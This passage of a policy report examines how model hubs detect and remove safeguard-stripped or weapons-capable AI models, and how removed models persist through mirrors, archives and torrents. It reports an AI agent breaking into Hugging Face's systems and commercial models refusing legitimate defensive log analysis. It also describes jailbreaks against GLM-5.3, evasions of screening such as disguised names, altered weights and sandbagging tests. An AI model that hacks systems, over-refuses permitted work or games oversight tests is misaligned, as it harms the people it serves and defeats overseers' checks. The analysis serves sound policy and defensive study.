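Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August how many tools it had identified as able to make such images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Her questions suggest that the figures weren't public, even though the harm had been in the news for over a year.

European law should make some of this information available. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on their moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026. A report should include how many notices a host received, what moderation it did on its own initiative and the median time it took to act on a notice. A report from Hugging Face is not easy to find, though one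 may exist.

The Act also requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to send the Commission a statement of reasons for each removal, which is published in a database. If Hugging Face removed the imaginary "Heron Uncensored", its statement should explain which law or term the model broke, whether someone complained and whether an automated tool found it. These details are most of what is missing from the October case. But the statement must not contain personal data, and a model's address on Hugging Face includes the uploader's username, so readers of the database might be unable to tell which model an entry is about.

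The Commission may itself look into Hugging Face's record. In July 2026 it said it was examining the AI Forensics findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act, as Brandstätter reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). A formal inquiry could obtain internal records that no journalist has seen, although it would probably focus on sexual images.

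GitHub is more open about some removals. It publishes the copyright complaints and government requests it acts on, with private details taken out. This lets outsiders see who complained, about which project and on what ground, and catch mistakes. In October 2020, for example, the American recording industry's trade association got GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Outside lawyers disputed the published complaint, and GitHub restored the program about three weeks later.

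The individual notices cover legal demands, however, and a hub would probably remove a stripped model under its own rules. GitHub reports removals under its own rules mostly as totals. Publishing a notice for each removal would be harder for weapons models, because identifying a dangerous model would help people look for copies of it. A hub could give inspectors the full notice and publish a version without the model's name.

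ModelScope has no comparable public case. It may have removed few models, or many without anyone outside China noticing. An agreement that relied on both American and Chinese hubs would need records from ModelScope at least as much as from Hugging Face.

### The missing weapons cases

None of the removals described here was made because a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that no hub has ever removed a model for that reason, because a government could have made a request privately, or moderators could have acted under a general heading such as illegal content. An exception is most likely to appear in GitHub's published notices or the EU database, but neither is organised around weapons of mass destruction, and an entry in the database might mention only a risk to public security.

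Such cases are also likely to be rare. Deepfake victims may complain and trojans infect users' computers, but a model that gives dangerous biology advice may harm nobody until an attack. Journalists can show that an image generator works by describing the picture, but they would need an expert to judge a synthesis route and couldn't responsibly print it.

### What prompts a removal

The recorded cases differ in almost everything except that outsiders were usually involved:

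| Case | Who prompted it | Ground | Time | What stayed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Researchers and other users | Staff judgement; no policy yet | First response in three days, full block later | Nothing known |
| Exchange attack code, 2021 | People who reported it to GitHub | Active attacks | Hours | Attack code for other products |
| Fake 23andMe model | Someone who warned the hub | Malicious code | Unknown | Nothing known |
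| Deepfake models, 2025 | Journalists | Apparently the ban on sexual content without consent | Up to five months online, then soon after the list arrived | Some listed models; the uploaders' accounts |
| Triangle104, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Copies derived from its files |
| GLM-5.3 derivative, October 2026 | Unknown | None given | Unknown | The uploader's other stripped models |
| Five models with malware, November 2026 | Independent researcher | Malicious code | About a day after publication | A copy on Ollama |

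The table probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, because journalists write about the removals they prompt, while a hub's own staff may delete a model without leaving any public trace. Hugging Face could be removing stripped models every week on its own initiative. But if it were searching systematically for models advertised for cyberattacks, Stokel-Walker would probably not have found several so easily a month after the October removal.

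Hubs seem to respond fairly well to specific complaints but do much less on their own, with malicious code as the main exception. For a weapons ban, this suggests that a government agency with the expertise to find dangerous models and the authority to report them to hubs might achieve more than a general order to moderate better. Transformer got some models removed with a list and no legal power. The agency would have to keep sending lists, though, since the same uploaders can post new models the next day.

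Most removals concerned a file's purpose or something hidden inside it. GPT-4chan is a partial exception because people objected to its output, and the Exchange code is another because it demonstrably worked against real servers. The October decision seems to have been about marketing, since a similar model from the same uploader stayed up under a milder name. In the cases involving language models, the hub never published a test of how much the model would help an attacker.

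## Tests for telling dangerous models from ordinary ones

A hub that had to remove dangerous models would first have to find them among more than 3 million repositories. It could read their descriptions, match their files against a list, compare their weights with those of known models, or run them and ask them questions. The quicker methods find models stripped of their safeguards fairly well, as long as the uploaders aren't hiding anything. But they don't measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and the tests that do need experts and can take weeks for one model.

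### Reading names and descriptions

The simplest screen is a program that searches each repository's name, tags and description for words such as "uncensored". Because it doesn't open the weights, a hub could run it on every upload at almost no cost. But it makes a lot of mistakes. In the test by Lin and colleagues, the keyword search was right 74% of the time, compared with about 99% for their graph of which models derive from which.

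Lin and colleagues then ran 84 randomly chosen models from the 11,598 that the graph method had classed as uncensored, and found that all 84 were uncensored. One model they tested answered 92.73% of their harmful requests. The main clue on its page that it was uncensored was the name of a toxic training dataset.

A perfect score on 84 models doesn't rule out errors. If 3.5% of the method's classifications were wrong, a random sample of 84 would still contain no mistakes about one time in twenty:

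(1 − 0.035)⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05.

Up to about 400 of the 11,598 flagged models could be wrongly classified, which is still a very good result for a program that reads only text. But the sample doesn't show how many uncensored models the method missed. Under a rule against deliberately removing safeguards, flagging models that never had any would also be an error.

This kind of screen fails when uploaders choose innocuous names and don't disclose the original model or the training data. A hub could require uploaders to declare what each model derives from, which would at least make a false declaration a breach of its terms, but the hub would still need a way to detect false declarations.

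### Matching files against a list

A hub can give every file a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint completely. If the hub keeps the fingerprints of models it has removed, it can recognise an identical upload almost instantly, with almost no risk of mistaking an innocent file for a removed model. Online platforms already use similar lists to block known abuse images and terrorist videos.

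Any change to the file, including compression, defeats an exact match. Most of the repositories that 10a Labs counted contained compressed copies, so a list of only the stripped originals would miss them. The hub could run the usual compression programs itself and add the results to its list, but a redistributor who used different settings would probably produce a different file.

The hub also has to find a model by some other means before it can list it. Matching therefore doesn't help with new models and works best after a removal, to stop people from uploading the same file again.

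### Comparing weights to establish descent

Changing a model usually leaves most of its weights close to their original values. Two models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated weights, even if they are the same size and learned from similar text. A stripped or lightly retrained Heron still has weights close to Heron's, and compression rounds the numbers without destroying the pattern. A hub that kept copies of the main open-weight models could compare each upload with them and identify which one it came from, regardless of how the uploader described it.

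Bengio and colleagues describe methods of this kind for inferring whether someone made one model by further training another. They also describe watermarks, patterns that a developer hides in the weights before release so that others can recognise the model later. Watermarks need the developer's cooperation and only help if they survive later changes to the model. Comparing weights requires neither the developer's cooperation nor a surviving watermark, but Bengio and colleagues give no error rates for it. A hub would want to measure those rates on heavily altered and merged models before deleting anything on this evidence.

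Comparing the weights should take modest computing power, because the hub already stores the files and doesn't have to run the models. A determined uploader could rearrange the weights to disguise the resemblance, or train a new model on the old one's answers so that their weights have little in common. Training a new model takes much more work than stripping the safeguards from an existing one.

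A weights check could identify which uploads are versions of Heron, but most descendants of a capable model are harmless. Someone may have taught Heron to answer in Welsh or to sort insurance claims. The hub would still need to find out which versions no longer refuse requests for weapons assistance. Bengio and colleagues also warn that overly broad tracking could turn into surveillance of legitimate research.

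### Counting refusals

The hub tests for refusals by running the model on a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Sokhansanj's modified models complied about four times as often as the unmodified ones. If every model behaved like the average for its group, a 50-question test would almost always tell a stripped model from an ordinary one. In practice, mistakes arise because ordinary models vary widely in how often they refuse.

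In a July 2026 pilot test, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests that would help terrorists. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. Testers asked each question once, without using tricks or retrying after a refusal. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards stripped out that anyone could download from public hubs. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

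Across the whole sample, however, models fully refused only 57% of the time. They complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when testers asked for the same technical content but claimed to be researchers. A hub that tested only with openly harmful requests would find most ordinary models safe, but it might flag many of them if it used only the researcher wording.

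Another 15% of the answers opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases would count these as refusals, so a hub would need to grade whole answers, which takes more computing and introduces the grader's own mistakes. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. An overall score could therefore hide the weakness most relevant to a weapons ban.

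At ten minutes per installation, the minimum that Lin and colleagues assumed, installing 3 million models would take

3,000,000 × 10 minutes = 30 million minutes,

or about 57 years on one machine. But a hub could use many machines, and once it had cleared the backlog it would only have to test new uploads. At around 3,000 a day, installation would take 500 hours of machine time, enough to keep 21 machines busy around the clock. Asking the questions would add to this, and the largest models need far more expensive hardware. Even so, a large company could probably afford it.

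Uploaders who know the test questions could defeat the test by training a model to refuse those and answer others. A hub would have to keep its questions secret and change them often, which would make it harder to explain a removal to an uploader who appealed.

The test doesn't suit adapters, which do nothing alone, or biology models that have no way to refuse a question.

### Testing for weapons-relevant ability

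A model can answer every question and still be useless to an attacker, so to measure ability, testers have to check whether the help works. This is easiest for cyberattacks, because testers can put a program with a known flaw in a sealed environment and see whether the model breaks into it, instead of judging how convincing its answer sounds.

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's safeguards and security separately and called its performance mixed. A hub would need both measurements because a capable model that refuses reliably calls for a different decision from an incapable one that refuses nothing.

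On 17 September, CAISI rated the successor, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. Irregular, a security research firm, also tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. It is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can sometimes carry out a complex attack, though a model that succeeds at least once may still fail on most attempts.

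Even for cyber abilities, the result depends on which skill the testers measure. The journalists Baptista and Chen report scores from GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, alongside those of Mythos 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. On a test of finding and confirming security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A hub that measured only the first skill would rate the models about equal, but the second is closer to what a ban on cyberattack assistance would prohibit.

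Help with chemical and biological weapons is much harder to grade. Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what an automated web search could assemble from public sources in a similar time. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the search could provide. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than the public material, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

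These results are worrying, but they don't show that nine models could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. The category includes ordinary explosives, which such a ban might not cover, and someone without training can fail even with an accurate procedure. A stricter test would have people try harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, but that would take far longer, and no hub could do it for thousands of uploads.

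Time is the main obstacle for the simpler assessments too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's 21-page report is dated 8 July, 22 days later. This is quick for a careful government test, but Hugging Face would have gained about 66,000 models in that time.

It makes sense to test ability only in the few powerful original models and apply each result to the models derived from them. If CAISI had found that Heron could build working attacks, the hub could compare weights to find Heron's derivatives, then count refusals to identify those whose refusal training someone had removed. Heron's result would usually be a fair estimate for these models, because removing refusal training adds no knowledge and sometimes makes a model slightly worse. The estimate would be too low for a model that someone had also trained on dangerous biology papers.

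Ability tests can understate the danger in other ways. Testers may give up sooner than an attacker would, and users may later connect the model to better tools. An uploader could also train a model to do badly on the tests it is likely to face.

Setting the threshold for a dangerous model is a political decision, and a fixed threshold would cover more models every few months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If states banned any open-weight model as good at hacking as today's best closed model, the ban might cover nothing at first and several popular models by the following summer.

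### Why most flagged models could be harmless

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a hub has 3 million repositories, of which 12,360 are targets (10a Labs' count of stripped models, their copies and related datasets). A screen that catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag about 11,700 targets and 29,900 other repositories.

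| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 11,742 | 618 | 12,360 |
| Other repositories | 29,876 | 2,957,764 | 2,987,640 |
| Total | 41,618 | 2,958,382 | 3,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

11,742 ÷ (11,742 + 29,876) ≈ 28%.

A hub that deleted everything flagged would remove more than two harmless repositories for each target, because the screen's 1% error rate applies to nearly 3 million harmless repositories. Lin and colleagues achieved roughly that rate on their known examples. For 90% of flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.04% of harmless repositories.

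The hub could have people check the flags. At 15 minutes each, the backlog would take about 10,400 hours, roughly a year's work for six people. After that, 3,000 new models a day would produce about 42 flags a day if targets stayed equally common. A small team could handle that, which weakens the usual objection that hubs are too big to moderate, at least for this kind of screen.

A second automatic test would help even more. Suppose the hub runs a refusal test on every flagged model, and this test also catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, 11,155 targets and about 299 harmless repositories would fail both, and 97% of the remaining flags would be right. But the hub would miss 1,205 targets instead of 618.

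The two tests' mistakes would probably be correlated, however. Models for writing violent fiction could fail both tests, since their descriptions use suspicious words and they rarely refuse requests. Ordinary models that nobody trained to refuse could also fail both. The real figure would therefore be below 97%, and a hub could estimate it by checking a random sample of its flags.

The discussion so far covers stripped models, which are much more common than models that would substantially help a weapons-maker. Nobody knows how many of the 3 million repositories contain models of the second kind, but suppose only 100 do. A screen with the same error rates would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 30,000 others, so about 0.3% of its flags would be right. Ordinary moderators couldn't fix this by checking the flagged models, because they wouldn't know which answers about pathogens were correct.

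### What a rule against stripped models would achieve

Even if a hub removed every stripped model, people could still download the originals, some of which rarely refuse harmful requests. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of the unmodified GLM-5.3 and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards in place.

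Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that closed models are safer. The comparison also favours closed models because their developers can add outside filters. But the finding about GLM-5.3 is plausible, since governments found something similar in another Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI reports that when it and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

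Z.ai said it had added safeguards against malicious requests and would keep the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while such partners evaluated the model, a delay that gave defenders a head start.

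For a model like this, stripping saves an attacker some trouble but removes little of a barrier. If each attempt to get round the refusals works 64% of the time, and the attempts are independent, three tries succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.36³ ≈ 95%.

The attempts may not be independent, because a technique that fails on a request once may keep failing. But the attacker works offline, so no company can notice the attempts and close the account. Stripping probably matters more for long tasks. A cyberattack may take dozens of steps, and an unmodified model could refuse halfway through. A stripped model would be more likely to continue.

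The rule would achieve more where the original model's refusals work well. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against such tricks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. If the stripped copies of GLM-5.2 disappeared, someone without the skill to get around the original's safeguards would lose access to help that the original refuses to give.

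This gives developers an incentive to release models without refusals. If a developer carefully trains a model to refuse, any version with those refusals removed is illegal, but releasing an equally capable model that never had them breaks no rule. States that wanted to close this gap would need a second rule for original models, such as minimum safeguards for those above some level of ability.

Tech Against Terrorism would put more of the work on developers. It wants them to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. If a very capable model's safeguards are easy to remove, it suggests restricting the release or withholding the model. Developers are better placed than hosting platforms to run this test because they know their models best and can test them before anyone else has a copy. But they also have an obvious reason not to try very hard,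 since a bad result could limit the release, so someone else would have to check their results.

States could also ignore refusals and have hubs remove any model above a certain level of ability. That rule would cover GLM-5.3 itself and would be harder to evade by rewriting a description. But it would also take the best open-weight models away from everyone who uses them harmlessly, including people who defend computers against attack.

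### The July 2026 break-in and the defenders' case

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. After cutting off the intruder, the company's security team wanted to use AI models to help analyse the logs, which meant sending them large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

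The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on infrastructure it controlled. Even apart from the refusals, running the model privately had an advantage because it kept the logs and stolen credentials from going to an outside service.

Anthropic blocks requests of this kind partly by choice. It accepts that all security capabilities are dual-use, and it gave Claude Fable 5, its leading public model, a larger safety margin than its other models. A larger margin stops more attackers and also more defenders. The company can adjust the margin later, but a later change won't help a team that needs an answer during a break-in.

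The incident is generally a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for stripped models, because the team used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it. The model would have stayed available if the hub had removed only stripped models. If the hub had removed every model with strong hacking ability, it might have deleted the one its own staff needed. They could have kept a private copy, but smaller companies would have had to plan ahead.

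Security researchers have other reasons for wanting models that don't refuse at all. Baptista and Chen note that turning a flaw into a working attack is a standard part of defensive research, since it shows whether the flaw is serious and whether a fix works. A model that stops partway through this work is a nuisance, and one that silently leaves something out is worse. Researchers assessing the danger of an open-weight model also need to test a version with its refusals removed, because that is what an attacker would use. If they test only the original, they may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something it only refuses to do.

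The best reply is that defenders can get such models without anyone publishing them. Anthropic offers Mythos, which is Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI requires organisations to register before they can use its models most capable of attacks. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to a preview of Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so vetted access has been useful to those who had it.

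Vetted access to a company's model is less useful to defenders such as a hospital in a small country or a volunteer who maintains a free program, who may not pass the vetting or may not hear about it until after an attack. The company also decides who qualifies and can change its mind, and the work runs on the company's servers unless it agrees otherwise. Open models have produced results for defenders too. eWeek reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, though the count doesn't show how many of them could be found only with a model that doesn't refuse requests.

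Opponents of open release point out that attackers gain from the same freedom. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals with private copies of such a model could manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them largely by themselves. A closed model's provider might notice this and cut them off. The defenders' case is therefore strongest if defenders can use the models faster or more widely than attackers, which will vary by organisation.

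An analysis in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening the security of their own and private systems. This is sensible advice about cyberattacks, because better models also help people find and repair flaws. It works badly for nerve agents and pathogens, because they have no equivalent of a software update that protects millions of people overnight.

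That difference suggests allowing more room for models that help with hacking and very little for those that help with biological or chemical weapons. Mythos shows that a developer can remove a model's cybersecurity safeguards and leave the others in place, but the makers of stripped models on public hubs usually try to remove refusals of every kind. A hub that ran separate refusal tests for each subject could permit a security model that still refused questions about pathogens. It would have to repeat the tests on derivatives, since someone could strip the remaining refusals.

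### Matching the response to the error rate

Wrongly removing a model can harm people other than its uploader. Software that downloads the model automatically may stop working, and researchers may be unable to repeat experiments that depended on it. If a screen made 29,876 mistakes, the hub would also face many appeals, and reviewing them would leave staff less time to look for dangerous models.

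A hub doesn't have to delete every model it flags. It could automatically delete exact copies of models that experts have already examined and banned, since mistakes would be extremely rare. A model that only has a suspicious description or answers too many test questions could stay up behind an identity check while someone reviews it. For a new model with strong biological or cyber abilities, the hub might reasonably block downloads until the tests are finished.

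## Where models go after removal

After a hub removes a model, people who wanted it can give up, settle for another model or find a copy elsewhere. Nobody seems to have followed a set of stripped language models to see how often each happens. The closest evidence comes from image generators that Civitai deleted in 2025, and older evidence comes from a leaked Meta model, pirated films and gun designs. Copies survived in every case, but the number of people who kept using them varied widely.

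### How Civitai's models reached Hugging Face

Civitai's models of real people were mostly small adapters, each trained on photographs of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 downloadable models for imitating identifiable people, the vast majority of them on Civitai.

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had begun organising on Discord, a chat service, as soon as Civitai hinted that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. The announcement gave uploaders "a short period of time" before the removals, which also gave these users time to download models from Civitai and upload them to Hugging Face, some of them with a program that moved models in batches. When 404 Media published its article in July, the Discord channel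 had hundreds of members who were still finding deleted models and uploading them again.

The new pages had generic names, so nobody could find a model by searching Hugging Face for the person it depicted. The archivists set up a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new location.

404 Media found the copies with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data on Civitai's models. Their list showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. About a tenth of these, over 5,000, had reappeared on Hugging Face. More may have reappeared later or elsewhere, but after two months of organised work, archivists had apparently not re-uploaded most of the deleted models. The re-uploaded models could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use, because archivists would probably save the most popular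 ones first.

Renaming a file doesn't change its fingerprint, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the fingerprint of each deleted file. Hugging Face records the same kind of fingerprint for the large files it stores, so it could have found every exact copy by comparing the two lists. It would still have needed to decide which copies broke its rules, since its content policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people. Two of the copied models, for example, depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might have wanted those for satire.

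Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and it removed some of the models only after Transformer sent it the models' URLs. Transformer found that just a few users seemed to have uploaded much of the collection. One of them mentioned the archive project in their Hugging Face profile.

### What was still available a year later

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, surveyed eight hubs for image models and found 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. Most were for sexual images, and many others copied copyrighted characters. One of the eight sites is an archive that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content rules. Of the 8,318 models the researchers found there, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

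The archive relies on other sites to store the files. For 2,099 of the models, its links led to Hugging Face, where the researchers found 3,820 files in 942 repositories. Hugging Face was therefore still storing much of the archive in 2026. About four-fifths of the repositories had an empty description or none at all, which makes them hard for users to recognise and report. But only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, which is a manageable number for a company to investigate.

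Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found a much higher figure in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of links that users of a 4chan board shared over 41 days in early 2026. They found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, and 98.7% of these came through one archive of removed models. Of the models from that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

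The gap between 12% and 63.0% probably comes mostly from how the researchers chose their samples. Wang and colleagues counted whatever their search found in an archive, while Cui and colleagues counted what people chose to share, and people have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. Both studies started from models that were still available and couldn't count any that had disappeared completely, so neither figure is the chance that a model survives removal.

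It is also unclear how many of the models' makers moved. Wang and colleagues found that the archive's listings jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, and describe this as a sudden mass migration. But new uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, and a one-day jump looks more like somebody copying a large batch than thousands of people changing hubs.

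Demand for sexual deepfakes seems to have held up. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined activity on seven forums around the time Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law on intimate images, and a large deepfake site closed. Activity moved to other sites and showed no sign of slowing overall. In five of the seven forums, the sections for sexual deepfakes grew faster than the rest of the site. One site's growth began in March, before the law passed. The paper suggests that users anticipated the law, but the site may have been growing anyway.

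*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of tools and models on 4chan rose in July and August 2025 and then fell back. It interprets the rise as possible displacement from Civitai. The two-month delay makes that explanation less convincing, and 404 Media's July article may have prompted people to look for the tools and models.

The migration worked because a larger hub, Hugging Face, accepted the models that a smaller one had banned. This is good evidence that a rule for one hub is easy to evade. It is weaker evidence about a rule that binds every large hub, because Hugging Face would then have had to remove the copies too.

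### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The hubs had been more cooperative in an earlier case, when Meta's weights leaked. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, and offered the files to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them.

On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove several copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights, and GitHub took the program down the next day. These requests had little effect on supply, because users kept sharing the files directly between their own computers, and other copies appeared on Hugging Face and stayed there for months.

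Meta's restrictions on LLaMA affected people who wanted to stay within its terms. The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users needed their own copy of LLaMA to combine with the differences. This added a step for legitimate researchers that anyone willing to ignore the licence could skip.

It is hard to say how much difference the notices would have made in the long run, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 to almost anyone who accepted its licence. After that, few people had a reason to look for the earlier, leaked version.

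### Four ways to keep a removed model available

A removed model can most easily move to another hub or registry, which needs a company willing to pay for storage and bandwidth and tolerate the content. A government can give orders to a company under its authority, and it can also put pressure on the firms that process the company's payments. Hubs routinely copy models from one another. Wang and colleagues found that the hubs themselves had mirrored 40.76% of the image models in their study. Stripped language models also spread this way, and 10a Labs found copies on both Ollama and Hugging Face.

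A mirror in a country outside the agreement needs a server, a domain name and somebody to pay the bills. Only that country's government can order the operator to close it. The states in the agreement can order their own internet providers to block the site, but they have to keep issuing orders. In *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist*, Van der Sar describes a Paris court order against sites showing pirated tennis. It covered six domains in May 2026 and 118 by late October. Nobody had taken any domain off the list, although the US government had seized one and a news site had bought two others. Quad9, a service that looks up web addresses for users, announced it would leave France rather than comply.

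A country can keep most ordinary users away from a foreign hub by blocking it. China bans Hugging Face, 404 Media reports, and Chinese users have ModelScope instead. But many developers publish the same models on both sites, so the ban does little to keep the models out of China. There is little public evidence yet of foreign mirrors set up specifically for stripped models, probably because Hugging Face still hosts so many.

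Torrents distribute files without a central server. The software divides a file into pieces, and people who have some of the pieces send them to people who don't. The file stays available as long as the participants have a complete copy between them. A government can act against the websites that list torrents, or trace and prosecute individual participants, but no single company can delete the file. Some developers openly release models by torrent, as the French AI company Mistral did in 2023.

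People have started to use torrents to protect stripped models. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only collection that rewards people for keeping rare copies online. On 30 November 2026 it had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, and 23 of them were stripped models. The repositories they came from were all still on Hugging Face the next day, without gates, so the members were preparing for removals that hadn't happened. This is evidence that some people would be ready for a large purge, but 23 models is a tiny part of the thousands on Hugging Face.

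The law may also push people towards torrents. A 4chan user quoted in *It Takes a Forum* claimed that one maker of image models shared them only by torrent "because he is American". If so, fear of legal trouble made his models less convenient to get but didn't stop him from sharing them.

Decentralised storage gives each file an address calculated from its contents. Anyone who knows the address can request the file from any computer that has it, and the file remains available as long as somebody stores it. A government could order individual storage providers to delete their copies, or order the operators of gateways (websites that fetch such files for ordinary browsers) to refuse certain addresses. Some gateways already use shared blocklists. Groups that exchange gun designs have used this kind of storage, but there is little evidence that many people use it for stripped language models,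 for which they have had easier options.

All these routes also work only if people can find the file. The Civitai archivists needed their lookup website because the disguised names hid the models from their friends as well as from moderators. An agency could focus on such indexes, which are fewer than the copies, but an index is small and easy to move, so closing one might not help for long.

### How much the size of a model matters

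Most stripped models are small enough for any of these routes. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had 226,310 repositories in the most common compressed format, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. That is an average of about 11.3 GB each. If the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs counted are of average size, they total

8,164 × 11.3 GB ≈ 92,000 GB,

or 92 terabytes. A hobbyist could store the lot on a handful of large hard disks. Sending copies to everyone who wants one would be harder.

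The most capable models are much bigger. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, and its smallest usable version is 217 GB, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article from the German news site KIberblick. That version is markedly worse than the full model. The table shows how long it would take to send one copy at 100 megabits per second, and at 20 megabits per second for a volunteer with a slower upload connection.

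| Files | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entry in the torrent collection | 28 GB | 38 minutes | 3 hours |
| GLM-5.3, smallest version | 217 GB | 5 hours | 1 day |
| GLM-5.3, medium compression | 467 GB | 10 hours | 2 days |
| GLM-5.3, uncompressed | 1,508 GB | 34 hours | 7 days |

A patient person can manage any of these downloads, but supplying the copies is harder. A foreign mirror that paid 5 cents per gigabyte would spend about $10,850 to send the 217 GB version to 1,000 people, though cheaper hosting exists. A torrent spreads that cost, but several volunteers must leave their computers on and give up a lot of disk space. The uncompressed GLM-5.3 is larger than the whole torrent collection that PyTorchKR describes.

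Large models could become scarce after removal more easily than small ones. But the leaked LLaMA models totaled about 220 GB and still spread within days. Size seems to discourage people mainly when they don't care much about the model.

Running the model is a bigger obstacle. *GLM-5.3* calculates that a computer costing just over €10,000 could barely load the medium version. It argues that anyone with that equipment could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines imply. The cost argument is persuasive, but a private copy also frees the attacker from a provider's supervision.

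### What happened when governments blocked pirate sites

Economists have measured displacement much more carefully for pirated films than anyone has for AI models. British courts ordered internet providers to block one large piracy site in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) used these blocks as tests, comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If the heavy users changed their behaviour more after a block, the block was probably the reason.

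Blocking only The Pirate Bay didn't increase the use of legal services. People went to other pirate sites or to services that disguised their location. Blocking 53 sites at once reduced piracy and raised the use of legal subscription sites by 7–12%. The 19-site block had similar results. *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier paper on the 2014 block by three of the same researchers, found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90% and total piracy among the affected users by 22%.

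Civitai's ban resembles the 2012 block because users could easily switch to a large alternative. A duty on all the main hubs would be more like the 2014 block. The researchers' centre received funding from the film industry, which had an interest in the result, but they also found that the 2012 block failed, which makes their work harder to dismiss as advocacy.

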